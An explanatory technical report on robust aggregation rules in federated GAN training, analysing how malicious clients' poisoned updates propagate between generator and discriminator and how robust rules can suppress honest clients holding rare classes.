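# Robust aggregation in federated GAN training and the effect of malicious clients

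## How is a GAN trained across many clients, and what does a robust aggregator do?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that learn by competing with each other. The generator turns random noise into synthetic samples, most often images. The discriminator learns to tell those samples from real ones, and the generator learns from the discriminator's output. In federated learning, many participants, called clients, train one model together without pooling their data. Each client, such as a hospital or a phone, trains on its own data and sends the resulting model to a central server, which combines the clients' models and sends the result back.

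Federated GAN training combines GANs with federated learning, so several hospitals could build a generator of synthetic scans that none of them had enough data to build alone. *A Systematic Review of Federated Generative Models* (Vedadi Gargary and De Cristofaro, 2024) compared nearly 100 papers from 2019 to 2024 and found numerous clinical applications of federated GANs. It also found that newer federated systems based on diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, converged better and needed less communication than well-known GAN-based ones.

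The server cannot check the data behind a client's update, so one dishonest client can do harm. Robust aggregators are rules for combining updates so that a minority of bad ones cannot control the result. Researchers designed and tested them mostly on classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories and are trained to minimise one loss. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), for example, tests 15 attacks against 17 defences in 2,040 settings, all with image classifiers. A GAN has two networks, one trained to minimise an objective and the other to maximise it, and far fewer people have studied how robust aggregators affect GAN training.

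### The GAN objective

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set up the competition as a game over a single quantity. The generator G takes a noise vector z, drawn from a fixed distribution, and outputs a sample G(z). The discriminator D takes a sample x and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x came from the real data. The objective is

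$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

where the first average runs over real samples and the second over noise. Training moves the discriminator's parameters so as to raise this quantity, which is highest when D outputs 1 on real samples and 0 on generated ones. It moves the generator's parameters so as to lower it. The generator can affect only the second term, since G does not appear in the first. It never receives a real sample, and everything it learns about the data comes to it as a gradient through the discriminator.

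For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs $p_{data}(x) / (p_{data}(x) + p_g(x))$, the real data's share of the total probability density at x. Goodfellow and colleagues substituted this into the objective and obtained $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real and generated distributions, which is zero only when the two are identical. The game therefore has one solution, in which the generator matches the real distribution exactly and the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere. The proof assumes that the networks have unlimited capacity and that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, but real networks satisfy neither condition.

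In practice, training alternates between the two networks. The training program draws a batch of real samples and a batch of noise, moves the discriminator up its gradient for k steps, then draws fresh noise and moves the generator down its gradient for one step. Goodfellow and colleagues used k = 1. They also changed the generator's loss, because early samples are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, and $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ goes flat, leaving the generator almost no gradient to follow. Maximising $\log D(G(z))$ instead leads to the same fixed point with much stronger gradients early in training. If the generator trains for too long without enough discriminator updates, it can map many different noise vectors to the same output, a failure now known as mode collapse.

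Many applications need samples of a chosen kind, such as a particular digit or diagnosis. *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (Mirza and Osindero, 2014) does this by feeding a label y to both networks. The objective keeps its form, with D(x, y) in place of D(x) and G(z, y) in place of G(z) (*Continual Learning in Generative Adversarial Nets*, 2017). Mirza and Osindero trained their model on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and could then generate any digit from 0 to 9 on request. The generator uses the label to determine which digit to produce, and the discriminator uses it to reject a realistic 3 when the request was for a 7. A conditional GAN therefore depends on the labels in the training data as well as the images, and a client can falsify either.

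### One round with plain averaging

The standard federated method is federated averaging, or FedAvg, and it is easiest to follow for a model with one network. At the start of a round the server sends its current parameters to a selection of clients. Each client starts from those parameters and takes several gradient steps on its own data, then returns the parameters it has reached. The server averages them:

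$$w^{new} = \frac{\sum_k \alpha_k w_k}{\sum_k \alpha_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is what client k sent and $\alpha_k$ is its weight in the average, usually proportional to the amount of data the client holds. The average becomes the starting point for the next round.

In an older and simpler variant, each client sends a gradient and the server takes the step. Much of the theory of robust aggregation is about gradients, but federated systems more often exchange parameters, because taking several local steps per round makes more progress for the same communication. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, stress this difference and aggregate parameters. The aggregation rule receives a list of numbers from each client in either case, so "update" here means either a gradient or a set of parameters.

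Honest clients send different updates because they draw random batches and usually hold different data. For example, one hospital may see mostly children and another mostly elderly patients. These differences in data are called heterogeneity, and they limit how much protection any aggregator can give.

### Three ways to split a GAN between clients and server

With two networks to place, designers have a choice that FedAvg for a classifier does not offer.

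In the most direct arrangement, each client holds a complete GAN, trains it on its own data by alternating generator and discriminator steps, and sends both sets of parameters to the server. The server averages the generators together and the discriminators together, then broadcasts both averages. Because it receives both parameter vectors from every client in every round, it can see a strange discriminator even when the same client's generator looks ordinary.

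Alternatively, the clients send only their generators. Each client keeps its discriminator and continues training it on local data from round to round. This reduces communication and keeps private the network trained directly on real samples. However, the server cannot inspect the discriminators, so if one has learned from corrupted data, the server can see the effect only in the generator that discriminator trained. Both schemes are usually called FedGAN, so results reported for "FedGAN" may refer to either.

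MD-GAN, short for multi-discriminator GAN, puts a single generator on the server and a discriminator on each client. The server generates images and sends them out. Each client trains its discriminator on those images and its own real ones, and then returns feedback: for every generated image, the gradient of the generator's loss with respect to each pixel. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_G} = \sum_x \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} \cdot \frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta_G}$$

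where $\theta_G$ stands for the generator's parameters and the sum runs over generated images x. The client supplies the first factor and the server computes the second. For an MNIST digit of 28 by 28 pixels the feedback is 784 numbers per image. The server averages the feedback across clients and updates the generator. It sees no client's parameters at all. A malicious client, for its part, never holds the generator and can influence it only through those pixel gradients.

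Each arrangement has at least one averaging step, and a robust aggregator can replace the average at any of them.

### What a malicious client may do

The usual threat model assumes an honest server and a fixed minority of malicious clients. If half or more of the clients were malicious, the server could not tell which group was honest.

In some attacks, the client corrupts its training set, by swapping labels or stamping a mark on its images, and then follows the training procedure faithfully. Zhang and colleagues call this data poisoning and contrast it with model poisoning, in which the client tampers with the training or with the update itself. Pillutla and colleagues classify attacks more finely, by the access they require. Corrupting a data set once, before training, requires only write access to the data. Changing the data in each round in response to the current model also requires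 read access to the model. Sending an arbitrary vector requires control of the client's software.

A client that may send anything is called Byzantine. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) assumes that such clients can collude and have complete knowledge of the system and the learning algorithm. Few real attackers are this capable, but *Byzantine-Tolerant Methods for Distributed Variational Inequalities* (Tupitsa, Almansoori and colleagues, 2023) explains that a method which withstands these clients also withstands every other kind of misbehaviour. This includes data poisoning, since a Byzantine client could send whatever update the poisoned data would have produced. However, such a guarantee only limits how far the combined update can move. It does not ensure that any particular client's influence is removed, and an update from poisoned data may look ordinary.

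To protect privacy, many federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates, but most robust aggregators need to compare updates one by one. Pillutla and colleagues made one robust rule, the geometric median, work with secure aggregation by computing it from a few repeated secure averages, which takes about three times as much communication. Their method still relies on every client following the cryptographic protocol honestly, and they use the word "Byzantine" only for clients that also break the protocol.

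### The standard aggregation rules

Plain averaging gives no protection against clients that send arbitrary updates. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that a single client can make the average equal any vector U. With n clients, it sends nU minus the sum of the other clients' updates. A variant of this attack works against any fixed weighting of the clients. Four replacements for averaging recur in the literature.

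To compute the **coordinate-wise median**, the server sorts the clients' values for each parameter separately and takes the middle one. The resulting vector may not match any that a client sent.

**Trimmed mean.** Again for each parameter separately, the server discards a fixed fraction of the largest values and the same fraction of the smallest, then averages the rest. That fraction must be at least the share of malicious clients, so someone has to guess that share beforehand.

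**Krum** selects one client's whole update. If the server expects f malicious clients among n, it scores each update by summing the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then keeps the update with the lowest score. Limiting the score to near neighbours guards against collusion. Blanchard and colleagues showed that if the score included all the updates, a few colluding clients could send distant vectors to shift the centre of the whole group, and another could get its update selected by placing it exactly at the shifted centre. A variant, MultiKrum, averages several of the best-scoring updates. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) points out that Krum requires the number of attackers as an input, while the medians do not. Krum's computation also grows with the square of the number of clients.

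**Geometric median.** The server looks for the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

$$\arg\min_v \sum_i \|v - w_i\|$$

Minimizing the sum of squared distances would give the ordinary mean. Because the distances here are not squared, a distant update pulls on the result no harder than a nearby one, which makes the method robust. There is no closed-form solution, so the server approximates the result by repeatedly averaging the updates and adjusting their weights.

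Krum and the geometric median measure distances between whole updates, while the other two rules treat each parameter separately. In a GAN, the server can aggregate the clients' generators and discriminators separately, or first join each client's pair into one vector. This choice generally changes the result of the distance-based rules but does not affect the coordinate-wise ones.

Suppose nine clients send the number 1 and a tenth sends 1000. The mean is 100.9, but the median is 1. The trimmed mean, with one value removed from each end, is also 1. Krum chooses 1 because the honest updates are at distance zero from one another. The geometric median is also 1 because it is the same as the ordinary median for single numbers.

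This example makes the rules look better than they are, because the nine honest clients agree perfectly. If they instead sent 0, 0.25, 0.5 and so on up to 2, their average would still be 1, but the tenth client's 1000 would move the median to 1.125, since the median of ten values is halfway between the fifth and the sixth. If the honest clients' deviations from 1 were ten times as large, so that their values ranged from −9 to 11, the same attack would move the median to 2.25, making the error ten times as large. In this second case, the attacker could get the same effect by sending any value from 3.5 upwards, including values well inside the honest range that no outlier filter would catch.

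### What "robust" means formally

An aggregator can be robust and still be useless. Yin and colleagues remark that a server that always outputs zero is immune to every attack. Classical robust statistics mostly required the answer to stay finite when a large share of the inputs was corrupt. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) argue in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that this requirement is too weak. Their example is a skewed distribution with mean 1.5 and median about 1.26. Even without an attacker, a server that takes the median of updates from this distribution will miss the mean by about 0.24, however many clients it has.

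The definition that Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, use addresses accuracy directly. Let δ, which must be below one half, bound the malicious share of the clients. Let ρ measure the spread of the honest updates, in the sense that the expected squared distance between any two of them is at most ρ². An aggregator with output $\hat{y}$ is (δ, c)-robust if

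$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat{y} - \bar{y}\|^2 \le c\,\delta\,\rho^2$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average of the honest updates alone and c is a constant that belongs to the rule.

The right-hand side depends on the share of malicious clients but not on what they send. The other factor, ρ², comes entirely from the honest clients. When they agree exactly, the error must be zero, as it was in the first version of the example. When their deviations grow tenfold, ρ² and the squared error that the definition permits both grow a hundredfold, as the median's squared error did in the second version. A better rule can lower c, but Tupitsa and colleagues note that no rule can guarantee an error of smaller order than δρ². This is because a malicious client can always send an update that could have come from an honest client at the edge of the range, and the server cannot tell the difference.

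Krum and the two medians fail this definition in their plain form. With no malicious clients, δ is zero, so the aggregator would have to return the exact average, which a median generally does not. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi propose a remedy called bucketing. The server shuffles the updates, averages them within small random groups, and applies the rule to the group averages. Averaging makes the inputs more alike, and with groups of s clients it cuts the honest ρ² by a factor of s. Grouping also lets one malicious client spoil its whole group, which can multiply the malicious share by s. With a suitable group size, all three rules meet the definition, but the bound for the coordinate-wise median carries an extra factor equal to the number of parameters, which can be in the millions for a neural network. The researchers suspect that this factor comes from how they measure distance, because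 the coordinate-wise median often beat Krum in their experiments.

*Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent, related definition, (f, κ)-robustness, as the currently accepted one. It requires the squared error to be at most κ times the average squared distance of the honest updates from their own mean, whichever n − f updates are honest. Plain Krum satisfies this definition because the definition allows some error even when no client is malicious. Bareilles and colleagues also gave the first proof that MultiKrum satisfies it. By their formulas, with ten clients, one of them malicious, no rule can have a κ below 0.125. The best κ is between 0.8 and about 6.6 for Krum, and between 0.5 and about 2.6 for the version of MultiKrum that averages nine updates. These ranges are wide for rules in everyday use, and the error allowed by any given κ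 grows with the spread of the honest updates.

Both definitions bound the error in the vector that the server computes in one round of aggregation, but not the effect of that error on training over many rounds.

### Measuring what the generator produces

Damage to a classifier shows up as lost accuracy on test data, but a generator's output can't be scored this way because it has no correct answers. Goodfellow and colleagues estimated how probable real test images were under a distribution fitted to the generated ones, and acknowledged that this method had high variance and worked poorly in high dimensions. Later studies of image generators mostly report the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which *Lower Dimensional Kernels for Video Discriminators* (2019) lists among the standard benchmarks.

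FID compares two sets of images, one real and one generated. An image classifier named Inception, already trained on photographs, converts every image into a list of features. The evaluator computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the features in each set, and then

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

with r for real and g for generated. Lower is better. Mode collapse raises the score, because a generator that repeats itself has too little covariance. But FID is one number for a whole set. It does not identify bad images, and a defect in a few of them hardly moves the averages. It also ignores labels. A conditional generator that draws a perfect 7 whenever someone asks for a 3, and a perfect 3 for every 7, could have an excellent FID, because the set as a whole still looks right. The score varies with the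 number of images too, and features learned from photographs may suit digits or medical scans badly, so FID values from different experiments are seldom comparable.

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) compares two images. It passes both through a trained network and adds up the differences between their internal features, with weights fitted to human judgements of which images look alike. A lower score means the images are more alike. LPIPS is useful when each generated image has an obvious counterpart, such as the picture that an unattacked generator produces from the same noise. It measures diversity poorly, because a generator that has collapsed to one excellent image can score very well if the evaluator compares each output with the nearest real image. Some evaluators instead average LPIPS over pairs of generated images, in which case a higher score is better. Readers therefore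 need to know which pairs were compared to interpret a reported score.

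## How does an error in one network's update reach the other?

The harm from the error that remains after robust aggregation depends on how later rounds affect it. When a model minimises a single loss, every honest step reduces that loss, so later steps tend to correct an earlier mistake. The two networks in a GAN do not minimise a common loss. A step that helps the generator usually hurts the discriminator, and the discriminator's response changes what the generator should do next. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to GANs, describes players that can "repeatedly undo each others' progress". Games with only two variables show how this happens, and how an error in one player's update can reach the other player.

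### A game that fails without an attacker

Let f(x, y) = xy, where x is the generator's only parameter and y is the discriminator's. The generator changes x to lower f, and the discriminator changes y to raise it. The solution is x = y = 0, where neither network can do better by changing only its own parameter.

*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) derives this game from a very small GAN in which each network only multiplies its input by a number. The GAN uses the objective of the Wasserstein GAN, a variant whose discriminator gives a score instead of a probability. Here x corresponds to the gap between the average real sample and the average generated one, and y to the slope of the discriminator.

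The gradient of f is y in the x direction and x in the y direction. If both players step at once with step size η, then

$$x_{new} = x - \eta y, \qquad y_{new} = y + \eta x$$

If we square the updated values of x and y and add them, the cross terms cancel, and x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + η². With η = 0.1, the distance from the solution grows by a factor of about 1.005 at every step, or about 145 times in 1,000 steps. This happens even though the gradients are exact and every client is honest. A smaller step size slows the outward spiral but does not stop it.

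Updating the two networks in turn helps somewhat. Gidel and colleagues proved that if the discriminator responds to the generator's new position, the distance to the solution stays bounded but does not shrink to zero, so the networks circle the solution forever. Real GANs are more complex than this, and Tupitsa and colleagues note that alternating steps work well in practice. But *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) found that simultaneous descent fails to converge on a minimal example even with the generator loss that most people use. A server therefore can't conclude that someone is attacking a federated GAN just because it fails to converge.

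The extragradient method corrects the spiral by taking the ordinary step only as a trial. It measures the gradients at the trial point, returns to the starting point, and takes the real step with those gradients. From (1, 0), the ordinary step leads to (1, 0.1), which is further from the solution. At that trial point the gradient for x is 0.1 instead of 0, so the real step leads to (0.99, 0.1), which is 0.995 from the solution. Each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴, and after 1,000 steps about 0.7% of the original distance is left.

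Extragradient is less reliable when gradients are noisy. Mishchenko, Kovalev and colleagues (2019) note in *Revisiting Stochastic Extragradient* that an existing version for noisy gradients diverges on a simple problem of the xy type when the parameters are unbounded, and they propose a different way of sampling to fix it. *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively* (2020) achieves convergence on such games by using different sizes for the trial step and the real step. Extragradient also requires more communication. In the robust version that Adibi, Mitra and colleagues (2022) present in *Distributed Statistical Min-Max Learning in the Presence of Byzantine Agents*, every client sends gradients twice per step, once at the current point and once at the trial point, so a malicious client has two chances to interfere and the server has to trim outliers both times.

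### A constant error in the discriminator's update

To see what an attacker adds, it helps to start from a game that plain simultaneous steps can solve:

$$f(x, y) = xy + \frac{\mu}{2}x^2 - \frac{\mu}{2}y^2, \qquad \mu = 0.1$$

The two new terms pull each player gently towards zero. With step size 0.1 the players now converge. (In fact the updates are identical to those of the extragradient method on xy, because looking ahead by η has the same effect as adding curvature of size η.)

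An attacker who sends the same skewed value every round can hold a median or a trimmed mean slightly off-centre indefinitely. Suppose the aggregator's result for the discriminator is always 0.5 too low, while the generator's part is exactly right. The server then applies

$$x_{new} = x - \eta(y + \mu x), \qquad y_{new} = y + \eta(x - \mu y - 0.5)$$

Training settles where both brackets are zero. Setting the generator's bracket to zero gives y = −0.1x. Substituting that into the discriminator's bracket gives 1.01x = 0.5, so x ≈ 0.495 and y ≈ −0.05. Nearly all of the error that entered through the discriminator therefore ends up in the generator.

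In the discriminator's bracket, x has to cancel most of the −0.5, because its coefficient is 1 and y's is only 0.1. So y drifts downwards and pushes x up until the bracket cancels. Starting from the true solution, y falls to about −0.51 after 16 steps, x overshoots to about 0.92 after 32, and both then spiral in. The disturbance in the discriminator is noticeable during the first few dozen steps, but the discriminator looks almost untouched once training has settled.

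Under plain minimisation of (μ/2)(x² + y²), the same error in y moves y by 5 and leaves x unchanged, because without an xy term only y can offset the error. The total displacement is ten times larger than in the game. The game transfers errors from one player to the other, but this comparison shows that games do not always amplify them.

How much an error in one player's update moves the other depends on how strongly each player's gradient depends on the other player, compared with its own curvature. With μ = 1, an error in the discriminator's part moves each player by 0.25. With μ = 10, it moves the generator by only 0.005 and the discriminator by 0.05. A real GAN's coupling can't be measured as a single μ, but it is unlikely to be weak, because the generator learns about the data only through the discriminator. Errors also transfer from the generator to the discriminator. With μ = 0.1,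 an error of 0.5 in the generator's part moves mostly the discriminator.

The extragradient method does not help against this kind of error. On the function xy, with the same error of 0.5 in both of its gradient measurements, the method stops the spiral but settles at x = 0.5, y = 0.

In the small Wasserstein GAN, the discriminator's gradient is the gap between the real and generated averages. Subtracting 0.5 from it gives exactly the gradient that honest clients would send if all the real data had shifted by 0.5. The generator then learns the shifted data, and the discriminator ends up nearly flat, as it would after successful training.

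### How the discriminator scales the generator's gradient

In the games above, the discriminator's parameter is all or most of the generator's gradient. In a real GAN, the discriminator affects both the direction and the size of that gradient, and the effect on size depends on which loss the generator uses.

A discriminator usually computes an unbounded score C, the logit, for each image and converts it to a probability with the sigmoid function, D = sigmoid(C). *The relativistic discriminator* (2018) interprets C as how realistic the image looks, with negative values for images that look fake. By the chain rule, the generator's gradient for one image is the product of three factors: the derivative of the loss with respect to C, the derivative of C with respect to the pixels, and the derivative of the pixels with respect to the generator's parameters. The first factor has magnitude D for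 the original loss, log(1 − D), and 1 − D for the usual replacement, −log D. Researchers call the original loss saturating and the replacement non-saturating.

| D(G(z)) | Size of the factor under log(1 − D) | Size of the factor under −log D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

When the discriminator's estimate that generated images are real, D, falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the factor that scales the generator's gradient shrinks fiftyfold under the saturating loss and nearly doubles under the non-saturating one. A discriminator that classifies every image as real has the reverse effect.

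Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, measured how the generator's whole gradient changes as the discriminator trains. They trained a DCGAN, a standard convolutional GAN for images, for 1, 10 or 25 epochs, then froze the generator and trained a discriminator against it from scratch. Under the saturating loss, the generator's gradient shrank quickly, in the best case by five orders of magnitude after 4,000 discriminator steps. This agrees with their theorem that the gradient goes to zero as the discriminator approaches a perfect one. Under the non-saturating loss, the gradient grew and became noisier, except when the GAN had already converged, and updates made with it clearly lowered sample quality.

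The leading factor, 1 − D, can never exceed 1, so it can at most double from its value at D = 0.5. Any further growth in the gradient must come from the derivative of C with respect to the pixels, which has no upper limit. Arjovsky and Bottou also proved that the gradient can have infinite variance under the non-saturating loss, but their proof assumes that the errors in D and in its slope are independent, which they admit is too strong an assumption.

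Researchers disagree about whether it is harmful for the discriminator to overpower the generator. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* considers it harmless if the loss does not saturate, and recommends training the discriminator on slightly softened labels if the gradients become too large. Arjovsky and Bottou's experiment is evidence against this view, at least for a discriminator trained close to its optimum on a fixed generator. In a federated GAN, such a discriminator can come from an honest client that overfits a small data set as well as from an attacker.

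No experiment above measured how a server that filters generator updates by size would treat a client with an overconfident discriminator, so what follows is inference. Under the saturating loss, that client would send a generator that had hardly changed, and filters that look for unusually large updates would accept it. Krum might even prefer it. Suppose each honest update is a shared vector m plus independent noise with expected squared length σ². Two honest updates then lie at an average squared distance of 2σ² from each other, but an update of zero lies at an average of only ‖m‖² + σ² from each of them. When σ² exceeds ‖m‖², the zero update is the most central one, and a server that kept selecting it would stop training the generator.

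Under the non-saturating loss, the same client would tend to send large, erratic updates. A size check could catch these, but it could also catch updates from honest clients that had overfitted. A malicious client could avoid the check by training its discriminator to accept every image, which would make its generator update small again.

Both patterns may be invisible in practice, because many clients would use Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. Once that estimate has adjusted, a gradient fifty times smaller changes the parameters by roughly the usual amount. The size of the change would then provide little information to a server that receives parameters after many local Adam steps, although the scale would be directly visible in raw gradients, which the server receives in MD-GAN.

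### Why neither network's loss measures progress

If the size of an update is a poor guide, the server could instead judge the update by its effect on a loss. *On the Fragility of Contribution Score Computation in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a robust rule, Zeno, that does this. The server scores each client's update by how much it reduces the loss on a small trusted data set, minus a penalty, and averages the updates with the best scores. This test is sensible for a classifier but not for a GAN, because each network's loss in a GAN depends on how good the other network is.

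The problem occurs even without an attacker in the game xy, where the generator's loss is xy and the discriminator's is −xy. Starting from (1, 0) with simultaneous steps of 0.1, the generator's loss is 0.54 after 8 steps and −0.63 after 24, but the distance from the solution grows from 1.04 to 1.13 over the same interval. The discriminator's loss rises by as much as the generator's falls, and it will fall later as the players continue to circle the solution.

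Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, report the same behaviour in full-sized networks, where both loss curves oscillate and contain little information about whether the samples are improving. An attacker can exploit this because a ruined discriminator that outputs 1/2 for every image has the same loss, 2 log 2 (about 1.39), as the discriminator at the ideal solution.

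Scoring generators is no safer, because a generator that has collapsed onto the one image the current discriminator rates most realistic would score very well on a Zeno-style test. Scoring discriminators by how well they separate trusted images from generated ones would favour overconfident discriminators that leave the generator with too little gradient or destabilise its training.

Comparing different clients' losses within one round can expose a client that is unlike the others, even if no loss measures training progress. *Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis* (2022) bases its defence on such a comparison.

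Grnarova and colleagues propose a measure that does track progress, the duality gap. For a generator u and a discriminator v with objective M, it is

$$DG(u, v) = \max_{v'} M(u, v') - \min_{u'} M(u', v)$$

The duality gap evaluates each network against the strongest possible opponent instead of its current one. The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly at an equilibrium. In the game xy, if both players must stay between −2 and 2, the gap is 2(|x| + |y|). It is 2.9 at step 8 and 3.2 at step 24, which shows that the fall in the generator's loss is not progress. When Grnarova and colleagues trained a GAN on MNIST that collapsed to a single digit, the gap became flat and stable but stayed above zero. On natural images, it correlated highly with FID.

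Estimating the duality gap would require a lot of computation from a federated server, because each estimate means training a new worst-case discriminator and a new worst-case generator. Grnarova and colleagues use separate portions of the data for training the GAN, finding the opponents and computing the result. To vet ten clients' updates, a server would have to train twenty extra networks per round on real data, which it normally does not have. The estimate can also fail. *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues, 2020) showed that the estimation process limits what the gap can detect. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) attributes this to vanishing gradients, which can prevent the search from finding the worst opponent, and notes that perturbing the networks before the search helps.

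*Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017) argues that a GAN can reach its equilibrium without reducing its distance from the real data at every step. Even a perfect measure of that distance would therefore not justify rejecting every update that increases it.

### Aggregating the two networks jointly or separately

When each client sends both networks to the server, as in *FedGAN* (Rasouli, Sun and Rajagopal, 2020), the server can treat them as one vector or two. In theoretical work, Adibi and colleagues trim the two players' gradients separately, while Tupitsa and colleagues apply the aggregator to a single vector that holds both players. The choice affects only distance-based rules such as Krum, but it can affect them greatly, particularly if one network's updates vary more than the other's.

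Suppose honest generators typically lie at a distance of 1 from their mean, and honest discriminators at a distance of 10 from theirs. The squared distance between two honest clients' joined vectors is then about 2 + 200 = 202. A malicious client that knows the honest mean can place its discriminator there, at a squared distance of only 100 from a typical honest one. It can then move its generator about 10 away from the honest mean, ten times the normal spread, and still be no farther from honest clients than they are from each other. If the server ran Krum on the generators alone, the limit would be about 1. Rescaling each network's updates to a similar spread before joining them would remove much of this advantage, though the server would need a robust estimate of the spread.

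The formal bounds support the same conclusion. An aggregator with squared error at most cδρ² allows a squared error of 202cδ for the joined vector, all of which could fall on the generator. Applying the same rule to each network separately lowers the generator's bound to 2cδ. But it still allows the discriminator a squared error of 200cδ, and the curved game showed how an error in the discriminator can reach the generator over later rounds.

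Separate selection also has a drawback, because Krum might select the generator of one hospital and the discriminator of another. These networks have not trained against each other since the round began. If the hospitals have different patients, the discriminator may reject images for showing the wrong age group and miss the flaws that its own generator had. Joint selection keeps each generator with the discriminator it trained against. A server could also test the networks separately and exclude a client from both aggregates if either network failed. This would use the evidence from both tests but discard more honest updates.

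No study found for this report directly compares joint and separate robust aggregation in a GAN. Research on attacks is also generally limited. *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* (2026) notes that comparatively little is known about how poisoning affects conditional generators.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment with plain averaging and no attackers. Fan and Liu (2020), in *Federated Generative Adversarial Learning*, trained conditional GANs on two clients with similar data and varied which averaged networks the server sent back. They measured how often a separately trained classifier recognised the class the generator was meant to produce. On MNIST, returning both networks or only the generator gave scores of around 0.99, while returning only the discriminator or neither gave about 0.8 or less. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs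 in ten classes, returning both was clearly better than returning only the generator, which was much better than the other two options. A generator can evidently work well with discriminators that did not train alongside it, at least when the images are easy and the clients' data are alike, but on harder images the mismatch seems to lower the score.

Fan and Liu explain the poor result of sharing only discriminators by saying that the discriminators improve too fast and reject nearly everything, which stops the generators from learning. That fits the loss they specify, log(1 − D), which gives the generator little gradient when the discriminator confidently rejects its samples. A simpler cause may be that their algorithm returns the average of the clients' generators. When the server shares only discriminators, those generators drift apart throughout training, so their average need not be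 a working generator.

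## What does robust aggregation cost when honest clients hold different data?

Fan and Liu's two clients held similar data. In practice, one hospital may be the only one that treats a particular disease, so its honest updates will look unusual. A robust aggregator limits the influence of unusual updates whatever their cause. According to *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024), standard robust methods can filter out honest clients with statistically rare data, which particularly affects minority groups. A classifier that loses these clients becomes less accurate on rare cases, while a generator may never produce them and so fail at its main task of reproducing the whole distribution.

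### A rare class in one coordinate

Suppose ten honest clients each send an update for a single parameter. Eight send 0, and the only two with data from a rare class send 5. The mean is 1. The median is 0, and so is the trimmed mean that drops two values at each end. Krum also returns 0 if the server expects two malicious clients, because each 0 has seven identical neighbours. All three robust rules give the same result as if the two clients with the rare class had sent 0.

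No other rule with the same guarantee could do better. If the two clients that sent 5 were malicious, the eight honest updates would all be 0, and both formal definitions of robustness would require the rule to return exactly 0. The server receives the same ten numbers when those two clients are honest, so any rule that meets the definitions for two malicious clients must return 0 then too.

Bucketing, which averages random groups of updates before applying the rule, only partly fixes this. If the server pairs the clients and the two rare ones fall in different pairs, the five bucket means are 0, 0, 0, 2.5 and 2.5. Dropping one value at each end gives 0.83, which is much closer to the true mean, but tolerates only one bad bucket. Dropping two at each end gives 0 again. In one pairing out of nine, the rare clients land together, and dropping one value at each end removes them both. The average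 result over all pairings is 0.74, a modest gain over the 0.625 from a trimmed mean without bucketing that drops one value at each end and also tolerates one malicious client.

Bucketing works better in large federations. With 80 clients at 0 and 20 at 5, the plain median is still 0. If the server randomly divides the clients into groups of four, about 40% of the groups contain no client at 5 and about 42% contain exactly one. The median of the 25 group means is therefore usually 1.25. Twelve malicious clients could corrupt at most 12 of the 25 groups, which is a minority.

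Classifiers do lose rare classes in this way. Karimireddy and colleagues trained one on MNIST with 20 honest clients and classes of very uneven size. Accuracy was 98.75% with plain averaging and 80.36% with the coordinate-wise median. They attribute the drop to the model learning only the two or three most common classes. Earlier work by Karimireddy and colleagues found a similar failure when clients had identical data but used very small batches. Larger batches fix that problem, but they don't remove differences between clients' data, such as those between different hospitals' patients.

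### How a lost class could narrow a generator

The eight 0s and two 5s can also arise in a GAN. The best possible discriminator gives odds that an image is real, D/(1 − D), equal to the density of real images divided by the density of generated ones. Suppose ten clients hold equal amounts of data, two of them hold all the images of a rare class in equal shares, and the generator already produces that class at the correct overall rate. The class is five times as common in those two clients' data as in the generator's output, so their ideal discriminators give images of that class odds of 5. The other eight clients have no real examples of it, so theirs give odds of 0.

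The average of the odds is 1, which corresponds to D = 1/2, so the generator should change nothing. The median is 0, which would mean the image is certainly fake. A generator trained on the median would therefore learn to stop producing the class, even though its images of that class were correct.

Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Training Federated GANs with Theoretical Guarantees*, combine the clients' private discriminators into a simulated central one and prove that a generator trained with it can learn the target distribution. For ideal discriminators, averaging their odds, D/(1 − D), achieves this. But averaging gives no protection against a malicious client. If one of ten clients reports D = 0.999 for an image, its odds are 999, and the average is at least 99.9 whatever the others report. The generator would then learn that the image is almost certainly real. Taking the median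 would stop this attack, but it would also remove a rare class that only a few clients hold.

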